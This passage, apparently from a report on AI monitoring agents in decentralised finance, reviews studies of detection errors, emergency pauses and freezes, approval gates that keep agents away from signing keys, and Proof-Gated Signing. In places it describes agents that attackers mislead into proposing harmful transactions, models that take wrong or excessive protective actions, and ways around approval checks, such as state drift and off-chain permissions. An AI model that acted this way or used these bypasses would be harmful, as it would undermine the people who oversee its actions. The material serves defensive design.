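The confidence gate is harder to assess. It is meant to block interventions when the forecasts are too uncertain or extend too far ahead. On clean data, it blocked every intervention in the version with fixed rules. The gated language-model version should have faced the same threshold but still intervened in 16 different weeks. The formula in the paper doesn't explain the difference. It appears unable to reach the passing score of 0.6 even with perfect data, so a gate that followed it would block every intervention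 in both versions.

A gate that never opens prevents false interventions, but removing the two strongest actions from the agent's options would do the same more simply. A useful gate has to stop more wrong interventions than right ones, and none of these tests showed a gate doing so.

### The same error at the speed of transactions

An agent responding to a live attack has only minutes, and it usually judges a single transaction or session. Recent tests at this scale mostly measure whether a language model labels something an attack, not whether it recommends a pause, and their results conflict.

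In *TxBench*, Abdelaziz and Ali (2026) gave four lightweight language models the execution traces of 91 attacks and 102 harmless transactions. They chose most of the harmless ones for their resemblance to attacks and removed addresses so that the models could not recognise famous thefts. The models flagged only 2% to 6% of the harmless transactions but missed 57% to 96% of the attacks. None caught any theft that used stolen keys.

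A low false-positive rate could still lead to many needless recommendations. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, found 43% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless transactions. HOUSTON's historical test produced about 12,700 false alerts for every 100 attacks. If the model performed equally well on those alerts, it would flag 43 attacks and about 380 harmless transactions, so about 90% of its warnings would be false. This estimate is rough, because the false alerts might be easier or harder to judge than the transactions the models were tested on. The models also had no tools for checking anything beyond the trace.

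Rahman, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, found models that raised the alarm too readily. The researchers ran attacks and ordinary transfers on a test bridge and showed the records to five models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models were right in 47% to 67% of the scored sessions. Half of those sessions were attacks, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%.

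Most of the models flagged a legitimate change of administrator almost as often as a hostile takeover. Both replace the administrator's key. Knowing whether the existing administrator had signed would have settled the question, but the records did not show this, and the models had to answer yes or no. An agent that could check signatures and answer "cannot tell" might avoid many of these false alarms.

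Some models also flagged blocked attacks more often than successful ones. Llama 3.3 flagged all 400 records of attacks that the bridge had blocked, but only 100 of 400 records of successful attacks. A blocked attack is worth investigating, but the protocol has already withstood it, so a pause may be unnecessary.

The two studies used different models, records and instructions. Rahman and colleagues told the models that they were monitoring a bridge for suspicious activity, which may have biased the models towards reporting it. A team can't assume that a language model tends to raise too few alarms or too many, and has to measure the error in its own system.

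*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured actions as well as verdicts in ordinary computer security. Four models from late 2025 each investigated 40 simulated break-ins at a company and could isolate machines, block websites and reset accounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong action in 45% of its incidents, and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%.

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also took roughly 0.43 wrong actions for each correct one. An agent making the same kind of mistake at Millbrook would correctly stop new loans but also freeze repayments.

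The models checked trustworthy evidence about the particular machine, website or account before only 38% to 54% of their actions. GPT-5.2 typically acted at the fourth of 15 steps. Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh and made the fewest mistakes, but it took no protective action in 37.5% of its incidents. Every incident involved a real attack, so the test could not measure how often the models would act when there was none.

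### Designing for fewer needless interventions

A monitoring agent should collect evidence in a separate step from making its recommendation. Financial institutions also have to decide which money-laundering alerts need action. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) found that a language model given limited context for each alert did worse than conventional statistical models, while a system that retrieved evidence and checked the model's claims against it did best.

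DeXposure-Claw already separates evidence from recommendations but still intervened too often. Its ticket rules don't require the evidence to fit the action. At Millbrook, fixed code could withhold a recommended pause unless the file contained evidence that distinguishes an attack from normal use, such as a large gap between the oracle's price and prices elsewhere. A successful simulation alone would not be enough.

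An agent should not make strong recommendations based on poor data, and it should test each essential source separately. If the reference prices were ten minutes old, Millbrook's software could withhold the recommendation to pause, even if the other data looked sound. It should still send the keyholders the alert and explain which prices were out of date. Similarly, DeXposure-Claw continues to release alerts and stress-test results in safe mode.

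The same kind of rule can limit what an agent may dismiss. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested language models on simulated attacks against a large technology company. A model free to close alerts removed 90% of the false positives but also 31% to 44% of the attacks it saw. Canale then had fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to human analysts and let the model close others only when it was highly confident. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulations, but it dismissed four attacks in three new ones.

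A team also has to count false interventions. Their rate alone is not enough, because an agent can improve it by staying silent, as happened with the fixed rules in the DeXposure-Claw test. The record should include how many strong recommendations the agent made, how many were wrong and how many attacks it failed to act on.

Needless recommendations are harder to count in live use than in past data, because a pause that stops a theft may look needless when no loss follows. If Millbrook paused new loans after the first suspicious withdrawal and nothing else happened, reviewers could not tell from that alone whether the pause had worked or had never been necessary. They would have to re-examine the evidence, starting with whether the token had really been worth $6.

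## Who approves a response, and what exactly do they approve?

The harm from a needless intervention depends on what people approved. A warning takes up a few minutes of someone's time, while a change to a protocol's code can move everyone's money. A team therefore has to decide, before any attack, which responses the agent may propose and who may authorise each one.

### From a warning to new code

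The table runs from the mildest response to the strongest.

| Response | Can people reverse it? | Who suffers if it is a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Yes, except that nobody can recall a public warning | Reviewers lose time; a public warning may make depositors flee |
| Raise monitoring | Yes, at once | Reviewers, who get more false alarms |
| Cap withdrawals | Yes, but some withdrawals arrive late | Depositors who need a large sum quickly |
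| Pause one function | Yes, but users can't recover missed opportunities | People who need that function |
| Pause the protocol | Yes, with the same limit | All users, including borrowers trying to save their collateral |
| Freeze an account | Usually, if the money stays where it is | The account's owner, and anyone the owner has to pay |
| Upgrade code | Developers can restore the old code, but perhaps not money that the new code moved | Potentially everyone |

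The order is approximate. A freeze affects fewer people than a pause, but it takes away one person's control of their money, so it needs evidence about that person as well as the protocol.

Lido pools users' ether to help run Ethereum and earn rewards. It has a quota on shutting down the machines that earn those rewards, according to Goverland, a service that summarises governance proposals. Each shutdown uses up some of the quota, which refills over time. A quota like this is always in force, so it slows an attacker without anyone having to make a decision during the attack.

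A pause can also leave users free to withdraw their money. Gauntlet's *guide to protocol risk controls* describes a "Pause Guardian" used by protocols that share Compound's governance software. The guardian can stop deposits, loans, transfers and liquidations for a single asset. It can't stop people from repaying loans or withdrawing their deposits, and only a governance vote can lift the pause. Even this limited power can do harm if the guardian stops liquidations while prices are falling, because lenders may end up with loans worth more than the collateral behind them.

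The power to pause a protocol does not include the power to reverse its past transactions. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) show this in *Systematizing DAO Governance* with a case from September 2021, when a change that Compound's voters had approved contained an error and paid out tokens it should not have.

### Scope and authority

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, classify emergency powers by how much they affect and by who can use them. They distinguish five scopes, shown here with examples for Millbrook:

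- network: halt the whole blockchain;
- asset: block one token wherever people use it;
- protocol: pause all of Millbrook;
- module: pause only new loans at Millbrook;
- account: freeze the borrower's address.

Authority to approve a response can lie with a fixed set of keyholders, a delegated council, or a full governance vote. Keyholders and councils may both use a multisig, but a council acts under a mandate from the wider community, often with limits on its powers and a duty to report.

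In November 2025 Sonic Labs, which develops the Sonic blockchain, froze the addresses of suspected attackers. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but an attacker signed a permission that let an unfrozen address move the tokens. According to Elem and Talmon, 78.5% of the money was lost. An account freeze has to cover every way of moving the money, including permissions signed outside the blockchain.

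**A delegated council.** Arbitrum's token holders elect the 12 members of its Security Council (BeInCrypto, *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*, 2026). In April 2026 the council froze about 30,766 ether, worth $71 million, that an attacker had stolen from the protocol Kelp DAO (The Block, *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, 2026).

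Arbitrum's Security Council had no freeze function to call. *Security Council Emergency Action* (Arbitrum, 2026) describes how the council upgraded a core contract so that it could send a transaction as if from the attacker, moved the ether to an address from which only governance can release it, and restored the original code. Contributors to Arbitrum prepared the transaction, and the council checked it before signing.

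The action affected one account, but the council used a power that could have affected the whole network. Supporters of the rescue pointed this out on Arbitrum's forum and asked for published rules on when the council may use that power again. A team that classifies its own powers should therefore record the most a key can do, as well as what its holders intend to do with it.

**A full vote.** In May 2025 an attacker stole about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The validators, who run the network, froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two addresses. After the theft and the freeze, a vote authorised the recovery of the frozen money, with 90.9% of the voting stake in favour.

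Elem and Talmon examined 52 interventions in detail: 38 by keyholders, nine by councils and five by full vote. Average success at containing the damage was 38% for keyholders, 54% for councils and 88% for votes. Votes take days or weeks, while the smaller groups usually act within hours. A vote usually came after someone else had already contained the damage, so the higher figure doesn't show that votes protect money best.

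Interventions limited to an account or a module had an average success of 43.5%, against 40.4% for those that covered a whole protocol or network. This suggests that a team can get a good result without shutting everything down. It doesn't prove that narrow responses work better, because teams may choose them when the attack itself is narrow.

### Activation, duration and reversal

Two multisigs with the same scope can still pose very different risks. Madhwal and colleagues add several properties to compare, including how the power is activated, how long its effects last and who can reverse them.

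Activation of a response can be at someone's discretion, tied to a threshold, or automatic. Requiring human approval rules out automatic activation. Zeng and colleagues, for example, propose a stablecoin defence that would not meet this requirement because it suspends a contract by itself when it detects a probable attack.

Both a pause and the right to pause can have a time limit. Balancer gave some of its pools a pause function that expired after a fixed period, so that users could eventually rely on nobody being able to interfere. When attackers hit Balancer in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools but not those whose period had run out. Elem and Talmon recommend letting the right to pause expire only after the code has met specific security milestones.

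A time-limited pause is easier to reverse than an indefinite one because it ends unless someone acts. Three of six committee members could trigger Lido's older, time-limited pause, according to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*. Goverland's *LIP-28* explains that making that pause indefinite took five of six because the effect would last longer and the decision was less urgent.

### How code enforces the approval gate

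An approval gate has to stop the agent from pausing Millbrook without approval, whatever the language model does. A developer's instruction to the agent can't guarantee this, because the model may misread it or follow a conflicting instruction from an attacker.

Security engineers call the underlying principle least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the powers it needs. At Millbrook, it would work like this:

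1. The agent can read the blockchain and run simulations. It has no signing key.
2. The agent drafts a transaction by choosing from a short list of permitted calls. Fixed code builds the transaction and rejects anything not on the list.
3. The keyholders review the draft and sign with keys stored on devices that the agent can't reach.
4. The pause contract checks that the call came from the multisig. It rejects the same call from any other address.
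5. The pause contract holds only the right to pause. It can't move money, change code or appoint administrators.

An agent that malfunctioned completely could then send false requests or fail to send real ones, but it could not pause anything or take any money. The keyholders could still approve a bad request, especially if their screens showed something other than what they were signing, but the damage would be limited to a pause.

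The fifth step matters because a multisig's keyholders can approve any transaction its rights allow. If Millbrook's five keyholders could also upgrade the protocol, two careless signatures could lose depositors all their money. Aave separates these powers in its access-control contract. An emergency administrator can pause markets, a risk administrator can set caps but can't pause markets, and only a pool administrator can replace the code of the protocol's tokens. A multisig that needs four of seven signatures holds the emergency role. A second multisig, which Aave describes as a final safeguard, can cancel dangerous governance proposals.

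Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes a stricter design, a contract that lets committees pause parts of Lido without a vote. Each committee can pause only the contracts assigned to it and can't choose how long the pause lasts. Once it uses its right to pause, it loses that right until token holders restore it. It also loses its authority if it doesn't send a test transaction regularly, initially at least once a year.

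The initial pause lasts 21 days. Lido's forum proposal, *CircuitBreaker*, allows 14 days for two five-day votes, in case the first fails, and the shortest timelock, which is four days. The other seven days are for investigation and preparation. A committee has to trigger the pause by hand because the system has no automatic detection.

The contract does not check in advance that it still has the right to pause a given target, and an upgrade could remove that right without anyone noticing. After trying to pause the target, the contract checks that the target reports itself as paused, and cancels the transaction if not. It is better for a team to find this fault in a drill than during an attack.

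### The approval request

Keyholders should be able to decide from the request itself, without having to trust the agent's summary. *When LLMs Sign Transactions*, by Zealynx, a firm that sells security audits, recommends that each request include the destination, the function, limits on amounts, an expiry time, the simulation result and a justification. A request for a pause also needs to include the most plausible innocent explanation for the activity and what could be lost by waiting.

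A request for Millbrook might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pause new borrowing for ten days. Sent at 14:09 UTC. |
| Evidence | At 14:02 a day-old account borrowed $4.5 million against a million tokens. The oracle values them at $6 each. The median price on three other exchanges is $1.10, from data 20 seconds old. At that price, Millbrook is $3.4 million short. |
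| Rival explanation | The token may really have risen in value. However, none of the three exchanges has shown a price above $1.20 in the past hour. |
| Not known | Why the oracle's price is wrong, and who controls the account. |
| Exact call | `pauseBorrowing()` on Millbrook's pause contract on Ethereum. No payment and no other calls. |
| Simulated effect | Using the blockchain's state at 14:08, new loans fail. Repayments, additions of collateral and withdrawals of deposits still work. No money moves. |
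| Harm if mistaken | Customers can't take out new loans until the pause ends or governance lifts it. |
| Cost of waiting | Another loan could go through in the next block, about 12 seconds away. Each loan of the same kind would leave Millbrook another $3.4 million short. It still holds $45.5 million. |
| Expiry | 14:39 UTC, or sooner if the price gap falls below 10%. |

The ten-day period is based on Lido's method. If a vote at Millbrook takes three days, two votes and the two-day timelock take eight days in total, leaving two days to investigate and prepare a repair.

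The rival explanation gives a keyholder something specific to check, because anyone can look up the token on an exchange. A statement such as "confidence: 94%" gives the keyholder no way to find a mistake. Without the "not known" field, a signer might assume that the agent had identified a thief, when it had established only that the loan lacked enough collateral.

The keyholders can also see from the simulated effect a problem that the pause would not solve. Depositors can still withdraw, so the first to leave will get all their money and the last may bear the $3.4 million loss. The keyholders might decide to stop withdrawals too, but that would harm different people and need its own request.

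Software can enforce this limit by having each keyholder sign a fingerprint of the whole transaction. If anyone later changes the address, the function or the duration, the fingerprint changes and the signatures become invalid. Zealynx warns that an "approve transaction" button doesn't provide this protection unless it is tied to the transaction's exact contents. The pause contract should also enforce the expiry time by rejecting the call after 14:39, because an expiry time that appears only in a message won't stop an old signature from working.

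### Why an approval can go stale

A fixed transaction can still have an effect that people did not approve. Ghosh (2026) calls this problem state drift in *Proof-Gated Signing*. A check before signing uses the blockchain's state at that moment, but other people's transactions may change prices, balances or code before the approved transaction runs.

One of Ghosh's test attacks uses a token whose owner can charge a fee on transfers. The fee is zero while the check runs, so a payment looks correct. The attacker then raises the fee to between 30% and 90% before a block includes the payment. The sender pays exactly the approved amount, but much of it may go to the attacker.

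At Millbrook, the oracle's price might return to $1.10 while the keyholders were still reading, making the pause unnecessary. It would be more dangerous if someone replaced the code behind the pause contract, because the approved call would keep its name and address but might do something else.

These cases need different remedies. Ordinary software can withdraw the request if the price gap closes. Writing that condition into the pause contract would be risky, because an attacker who controlled the price could make the pause fail by returning the price to normal for one block. Conditions on the call's effects are safer. For example, the transaction could cancel itself unless it left new loans off, repayments on, and all balances and administrative rights unchanged.

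### Proof-Gated Signing

Ghosh's system uses conditions of this kind to protect wallets controlled by AI agents. It assumes that an attacker may have misled the agent into proposing any transaction at all, and works in five steps:

1. It simulates the proposed transaction.
2. It lists the effects on the wallet, including changes in balances, in the ownership of contracts and in permissions for others to spend its tokens.
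3. A solver, a program that can prove mathematical statements, checks that these effects satisfy the owner's policy for every price within 0.5% of the current one.
4. It turns the result into conditions, such as the least the wallet must receive, and proves that any outcome that meets them also satisfies the policy.
5. The wallet runs the transaction and the conditions together. If any condition fails, the whole transaction is undone.

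The test policy limited the loss on each transaction:

permitted loss = 3% × value sent + $25

A $10,000 trade could therefore lose up to $325 (0.03 × $10,000 + $25) in fees and unfavourable prices. The policy also capped total losses at $5,000 per session.

Ghosh tested the system on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios. In 50 of the harmful ones, the attacker changed something between the check and the execution.

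| Check | Harmful scenarios stopped | Harmless scenarios passed | Drift attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | 40 of 50 |
| Simulation and policy, without final conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | 50 of 50 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | 0 of 50 |

The system stopped 131 of the 140 harmful scenarios. In the other nine, the attacker stole slowly through a series of trades that each lost about 1.8%, which was within the permitted limit. The session cap kept the attacker's takings below $4,800 each time. The system also refused three harmless transactions, all of them unusually large trades.

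Ghosh also had a Claude model review 120 of the scenarios. It stopped 58.3% of the harmful ones, whether or not it saw a simulation. But the simulation made the model worse at catching one type of attack, in which the attacker swapped a contract's code after the check. The model approved two of five such attacks without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulation had run before the swap and showed nothing harmful. Five cases are very few, but a human reviewer could easily make the same mistake. A request for approval should therefore state when the simulation ran and which of the contracts involved someone could still change.

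Ghosh designed both the system and the attacks, used simplified contracts and did not replay any real thefts, so the 93.6% does not estimate performance against real attackers. The proof covers only what the policy measures. An auditor found that the first version counted the amount a payment was meant to deliver rather than the amount that arrived, so the token-fee attack could get past it. The system doesn't cover signed permissions that never pass through the wallet as transactions, which were used to get around Sonic's freeze. It also fails if the agent holds the signing key and can bypass it.

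The tests did not include emergency pauses, but the method should work for them too, since a pause has a simple intended effect that a contract can check. The method could prove that a transaction pauses borrowing and does nothing else, but not that borrowing needs to be paused.

### Checking the call against the request

A transaction can also do something other than what its description says. A request to pause new loans, for example, might contain a call that pauses all of Millbrook. *Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, describes a system that looks for such mismatches in ordinary trades and loans.

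Arbiter compares a user's written request with the proposed transaction through a series of linked checks. Fixed rules check exact details, such as token addresses and amounts. A language model, GPT-4o, handles questions of meaning, such as whether the transaction fits the user's stated attitude to risk. Some checks are critical, and a transaction that fails any one of them is rejected.

The researchers built 18,000 pairs of requests and transactions from real activity on three protocols and introduced an error into most of them. Arbiter made the right decision in 96.2% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the protocol, and took five to seven seconds for each. GPT-4o with a single prompt was right in 61% to 69% of cases, and fixed rules alone in 44% to 83%. Arbiter's combination of a model and rules did better because the model tended to mishandle numbers and addresses, while the rules could not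 interpret the request.

Arbiter accepted between 0.1% and 3.0% of the faulty transactions. On one protocol, it also rejected about 9% of the correct ones, which would be a serious problem if a rejected transaction were an urgent pause. The faults were artificial, with one main fault in each transaction, but a real attacker might combine several subtle ones. Experts also have to design the checks by hand for each protocol.

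Because Millbrook has only a few permitted calls, fixed code could generate the description of each one, so the language model couldn't describe it wrongly. Something like Arbiter would be more useful for upgrades and parameter changes, which are too varied for prepared descriptions. Arbiter runs before signing, so the team would still need conditions in the transaction itself to guard against state drift.

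### What the log must hold

After a pause, depositors will want to know who shut them out and why. The blockchain records part of the answer automatically. Lido's pause contract, for example, publishes which contract a committee paused and for how long. It does not record what the committee knew at the time, so the team needs its own log with at least the following:

- the original alert, the agent's queries and the raw results, with the version of the model and its instructions;
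- the full request, including the rival explanation and the block used for the simulation;
- who approved, who refused and who did not respond, with the time of each decision;
- the exact transaction, the block that included it and the protocol's state before and after;
- when the pause took effect, what it covered, who lifted it and when;
- the later review, with its verdict on whether the pause was necessary.

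The log should include rejected and expired requests. Without them, a team can't tell whether the keyholders wrongly turned down a warning or whether the agent sends so many poor requests that people have stopped reading them.

Times in the log need particular care. *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction* (2026), a study of recovery from thefts that exploit users' spending permissions, records when each protective measure took effect and, separately, when the evidence for it became available. The log should mark unknown times as unknown instead of including guesses. If investigators discover a day later that the Millbrook borrower had links to an earlier theft, the log should make clear that this supports the keyholders' decision but could not have been a reason for it.

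Reviewers need the raw evidence as well as the agent's explanation. When Arbiter rejected a faulty transaction, its main reason fell into the right category in only 68% to 75% of cases. Many of the mismatches were different labels for the same fault, but a reviewer has to check the underlying data to know this. The agent should be able to add entries to the log but not edit or delete them. Publishing a fingerprint of each entry on the blockchain would let outsiders check that the team had not changed the log later, without revealing its contents during an attack.

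## Is there time to wait for human approval?

A theft can continue while keyholders read and sign a request. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how fast a thief could take the protocol's money and how much harm a needless pause would do.

### How long people take

Early responses were slow. *SoK*, a 2022 survey of DeFi attacks by Liyi Zhou and colleagues (not the survey of governance attacks with the same short title), covered four years of incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. Of 183 victims, 87 had an emergency pause. Only one of these had used it within an hour of the start of the attack, 25 had within six hours, and 51 had within 48 hours. Zhou and colleagues suggested that protocols did not yet have tools to detect an attack as it happened.

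Elem and Talmon report much shorter times for the 52 interventions they studied in detail. Keyholders contained an attack in a median of about 30 minutes and councils in 60 to 90 minutes, while full votes took days or weeks. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert rather than the first theft. They also count only cases in which somebody intervened. In their wider data, that happened in 130 of the 601 attacks where an emergency power could in theory have helped.

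Much of the delay in responding to an attack can come before anyone knows about it. In The Block's *Polychain-backed DFX Finance hacked for $7.5 million*, the DFX team said it heard of the suspicious activity 20 to 30 minutes after the first transaction. The team then paused its contracts within a few minutes of confirming the attack. A detector that alerted keyholders within a minute would have removed most of that delay and left the decision with them.

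Teams can also reduce the number of signatures required. Liqwid, a lending protocol, gave its core team a switch that needs only one signature and can halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes if an oracle fails. A separate multisig can pause the protocol too, but takes longer to coordinate. Responses take longer when a protocol runs on several networks. Radiant Capital's council needed nearly two hours to contain an October 2024 attack on three of its networks.

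Finding the cause usually takes longer still. TxRay took a median of 40 minutes, so keyholders who insist on knowing exactly how a theft works may decide too late. Knowing that money is leaving when it shouldn't is often enough to justify a pause.

### The Balancer attack

On 3 November 2025, attackers began draining Balancer, an exchange whose users deposit tokens in shared pools. Some older pools rounded an amount down when they should have rounded it up. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* explains that the error was negligible in most trades, but that an attacker could shrink a pool's liquidity until the error became significant and then trade back at a profit.

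The timeline below combines Certora's record with coverage of Balancer's post-mortems in Crypto Radar News (2025) and AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:45–07:46 | The attacks begin, and monitors detect them |
| 08:06–08:07 | A pause takes effect on the newer pools |
| 08:15 | Certora notices the theft and starts to investigate |
| 09:00 | Certora tells Balancer that it is investigating |
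| About 09:15 | The protocol StakeWise recovers some of its stolen tokens |
| 10:30 | Certora identifies the rounding error |
| 12:15 | Balancer contacts Certora and learns the cause |

The pause came 2 hours and 23 minutes before anyone had the right explanation, and wrong ones circulated in the meantime. Wang and colleagues note that the earliest analyses blamed faulty access control, which would have let the attacker use a function reserved for others. At 10:12, Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported that money was still leaving and the likely cause was a "compromise".

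The pause was just as useful with a wrong explanation, but the error could mislead anyone trying to work out which other contracts were in danger. According to Bankless, 27 other projects had copied Balancer's code. One was an exchange on the Berachain network, with about $12 million exposed. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that Berachain's validators responded two hours after the attack began.

Balancer's right to pause its older pools had expired, but the company said it had paused every pool it could (Payment Expert, 2025). The pause protected $19.3 million, and large depositors, including Crypto.com and Ether.fi, then withdrew their money safely.

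The attackers took $121.1 million from pools that nobody had paused in time. AMBCrypto subtracts the $45.7 million that defenders "protected or recovered" and concludes that the attackers kept $75.4 million. But $19.3 million of that $45.7 million was protected and never left its pools. Subtracting only the recovered $26.4 million leaves about $94.7 million, close to the $94.8 million theft that Elem and Talmon cite from Balancer's post-mortem.

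The Balancer pause is weak evidence for the speed of automatic pauses, although people often describe it as automatic. Crypto Radar News credits the pause to the automated systems of Hypernative, a company that sells monitoring, while Elem and Talmon write that the team triggered it after Hypernative detected the attack. Either way, the pause took 20 minutes. Check Point Research estimates that the attacker drained $128.64 million across six networks in under 30 minutes, so most of the time in which a pause could have helped had already passed. Much of the theft also happened while the attacker's contract was being deployed, so a monitor had no chance to inspect the contract first.

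A slower response by people recovered slightly more than the pause protected. StakeWise issues two of the tokens that the attacker stole. About 90 minutes after the attack began, its seven-member multisig destroyed tokens in the attacker's wallet and created replacements at an address its community controlled. This recovered $20.7 million, including 73.5% of the stolen amount of one token and all of the other. StakeWise could do this because it had kept the power to change balances and the attacker had not yet moved those tokens. StakeWise later began a vote to give up that power.

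### Pauses that take effect in seconds

Automation reportedly protected SparkDEX, an exchange on the Flare blockchain, from an attack. Hypernative's *How SparkDEX Saved $1.5M With Automated Detection of a Failed Exploit* (2025) says an attacker tried to take $1.5 million on 7 August 2025 and instead lost $85,000. Hypernative attributes the failure to its real-time detection. Amber Group separately traced about $80,000 that the attacker had moved to Flare the day before the attack, which fits the reported loss. But Hypernative sells the service, and we can't tell from a failed attack how much would have been stolen without it.

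On 7 May 2026, an attacker who had spent 57 days preparing deployed a contract aimed at Parallel, which issues a stablecoin called USDp. According to Hypernative's *How an Automated Pause Prevented a $1.52M Exploit on Parallel* (2026), the company's system recognised the contract and paused Parallel within seconds, with no person involved, and the attacker took nothing.

Under thresholds Parallel had set in advance, a mild anomaly alerts a person and a severe one triggers the pause. The team gave the right to pause to an address that Hypernative controls, because approval by a multisig could have taken hours. A governance proposal summarised by Goverland limits this right to stopping the bridge and the creation and redemption of USDp. Hypernative can't change the collateral or act as an administrator.

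The attacker would also have had to send tokens across a bridge, which takes about four minutes. According to Parallel's post-mortem, pausing the bridge in that time would have trapped the tokens even if the first transaction had succeeded. An alert keyholder who could pause the bridge without other signers might therefore also have stopped the theft, but a multisig that took 30 minutes would not have.

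An early pause can also turn out to have been unnecessary. In March 2026 an attacker exploited a contract connected to a token held by the protocol Alchemix. Hypernative (2026) reports that its platform paused Alchemix as a precaution, but the attack never reached it. The pause may still have been sensible, because nobody could have known that at the time. But a team that counts only the thefts it stopped would overlook the disruption caused by the pause.

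### The price of waiting

Elem and Talmon propose a formula for comparing emergency designs:

expected cost = standing cost + sum over possible events of [probability × (time to contain × loss per minute + disruption)]

The standing cost is the trust a protocol loses because somebody holds an emergency power, even if nobody uses it. Disruption is the harm the response does to users who had no part in the attack.

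The formula uses a single value for disruption, however long the pause lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That may be true of a brief halt in trading, but a borrower who can't add collateral is in more danger the longer prices fall. They also suggest estimating disruption by starting from one minute's share of daily volume, whatever the length of the pause. They describe these variables as tools for structured thinking, since a designer can't measure them with much confidence.

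A team choosing between an automatic and an approved pause also has to count false alarms separately. Suppose a thief can take $2 million a minute from Millbrook, and an automatic pause takes effect after one minute and an approved one after 20. If an alert is real, waiting for approval costs another $38 million (19 minutes × $2 million). If it is false, the automatic pause costs customers $100,000, a loss the keyholders would prevent by rejecting the request.

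If p is the probability that an alert is real, the two designs cost the same when

p × $38 million = (1 − p) × $0.1 million

p = 0.1 / 38.1 ≈ 0.26%

Automatic pausing therefore costs less than waiting for approval if more than about one alert in 380 is real. Check Point Research's figures for the Balancer attack imply losses of more than $4 million a minute, so the assumed rate of loss is not extreme.

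HOUSTON's test precision of about 0.8% is above the break-even point. Its estimated precision falls to 0.07% for a protocol that goes ten years without an attack. That is below the break-even point, so pausing such a protocol on every alert would cost more than waiting for human approval.

The break-even point changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Millbrook's situation | Extra loss from waiting | Cost of a needless pause | Automatic pausing is cheaper if |
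|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $38 million | $100,000 | Over 0.26% of alerts are real |
| Keyholders approve within 5 minutes | $8 million | $100,000 | Over 1.2% are real |
| Half of real attacks finish in one transaction | $19 million on average | $100,000 | Over 0.52% are real |
| All real attacks finish in one transaction | None | $100,000 | Never |
| A needless pause does more harm | $38 million | $1 million | Over 2.6% are real |

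Faster approval makes a large difference. If a detector sent a clear request and two keyholders were always on call, a five-minute approval would cost less than an automatic pause, even at HOUSTON's 0.8%.

For thefts that finish in one transaction, the table's figures are based on an alert that comes after the money has gone. If the alert is instead triggered when the attacker deploys a new contract, only a very fast pause can help. Suppose that one transaction would take all of Millbrook's $50 million and that an automatic pause would arrive first. The break-even point is then 0.1 / 50.1, or about 0.2%. Zhou and colleagues found that 56% of attacks left a gap between the contract's deployment and the theft. At Conic Finance the gap was 36 seconds, so even Millbrook's one-minute pause would have come too late.

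### What repeated alarms cost

A detector may raise many false alarms before a real attack, so the $100,000 cost of each needless pause can add up, even against a possible loss of $38 million. HOUSTON's alerts would cause 146 needless pauses a year at Millbrook, at a total cost of $14.6 million. If an attack came every ten years, the saving from automatic pausing would average only $3.8 million a year. Automatic pausing would pay for itself only if attacks came at least once every two and a half years or so.

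The real cost would probably rise with each interruption, because customers would start to leave. A protocol that paused every two or three days would also lose trust, and Elem and Talmon count that loss as a standing cost.

The solution is to require more evidence before the software acts. In an earlier example, the oracle's price differed sharply from prices elsewhere in 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless alerts. Fixed code can compare these prices in seconds. If it paused Millbrook only when they differed sharply, then at those invented rates it would make about one or two needless pauses a year instead of 146. The share of pauses that were justified would rise from 0.07% to about 6%. The code would miss one attack in ten, which the keyholders would still have to deal with.

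These calculations assume that money leaves at a steady rate, but real losses are very uneven. In Elem and Talmon's data, fewer than 50 attacks account for about 80% of the losses that emergency powers might have reduced. Most protocols will never experience enough attacks to estimate the cost of waiting accurately from their own data. The calculations also assume that keyholders approve every real request and reject every false one, which overstates their accuracy.

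### Pauses that people authorise in advance

The security researcher Taylor Monahan argued for automatic circuit breakers on a podcast on 18 November 2026. According to Basis Desk's *Taylor Monahan Urges Crypto Circuit Breakers Over Audits* (2026), an AI-written summary, Monahan said that audits catch about 90% of flaws and that formal verification, the mathematical checking of code, catches another 5%. For the remaining 5%, Monahan recommended monitoring and hard limits, such as blocking certain outflows, that take effect without waiting for a person. Monahan said this advice had changed over the previous six months, as AI tools increasingly probed contracts for flaws and also made monitoring practical for small teams.

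The percentages are rough estimates, but the Balancer attack supports the underlying point. Certora had checked Balancer's stable pools in 2022, partly with formal verification, and proved several important properties, but none of them covered the rounding of individual trades. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) likewise recommends monitoring and secondary controls alongside better testing.

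People can stay involved in a circuit breaker's decisions by approving a narrow rule in advance and reviewing each use afterwards. Basis Desk describes this kind of response at the trading platform Lighter on 17 November. An automatic safeguard identified unusual activity from a trader's stolen access key, and the platform suspended withdrawals. Lighter's security council then recovered about $5 million for the trader before withdrawals resumed.

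At Millbrook, the keyholders could let fixed code stop new loans for 30 minutes when the detector raises an alert. Repayments and withdrawals would continue. Lending would resume automatically unless two keyholders approved a longer pause. The code would hold a separate key with no other powers, and every use would go into the log.

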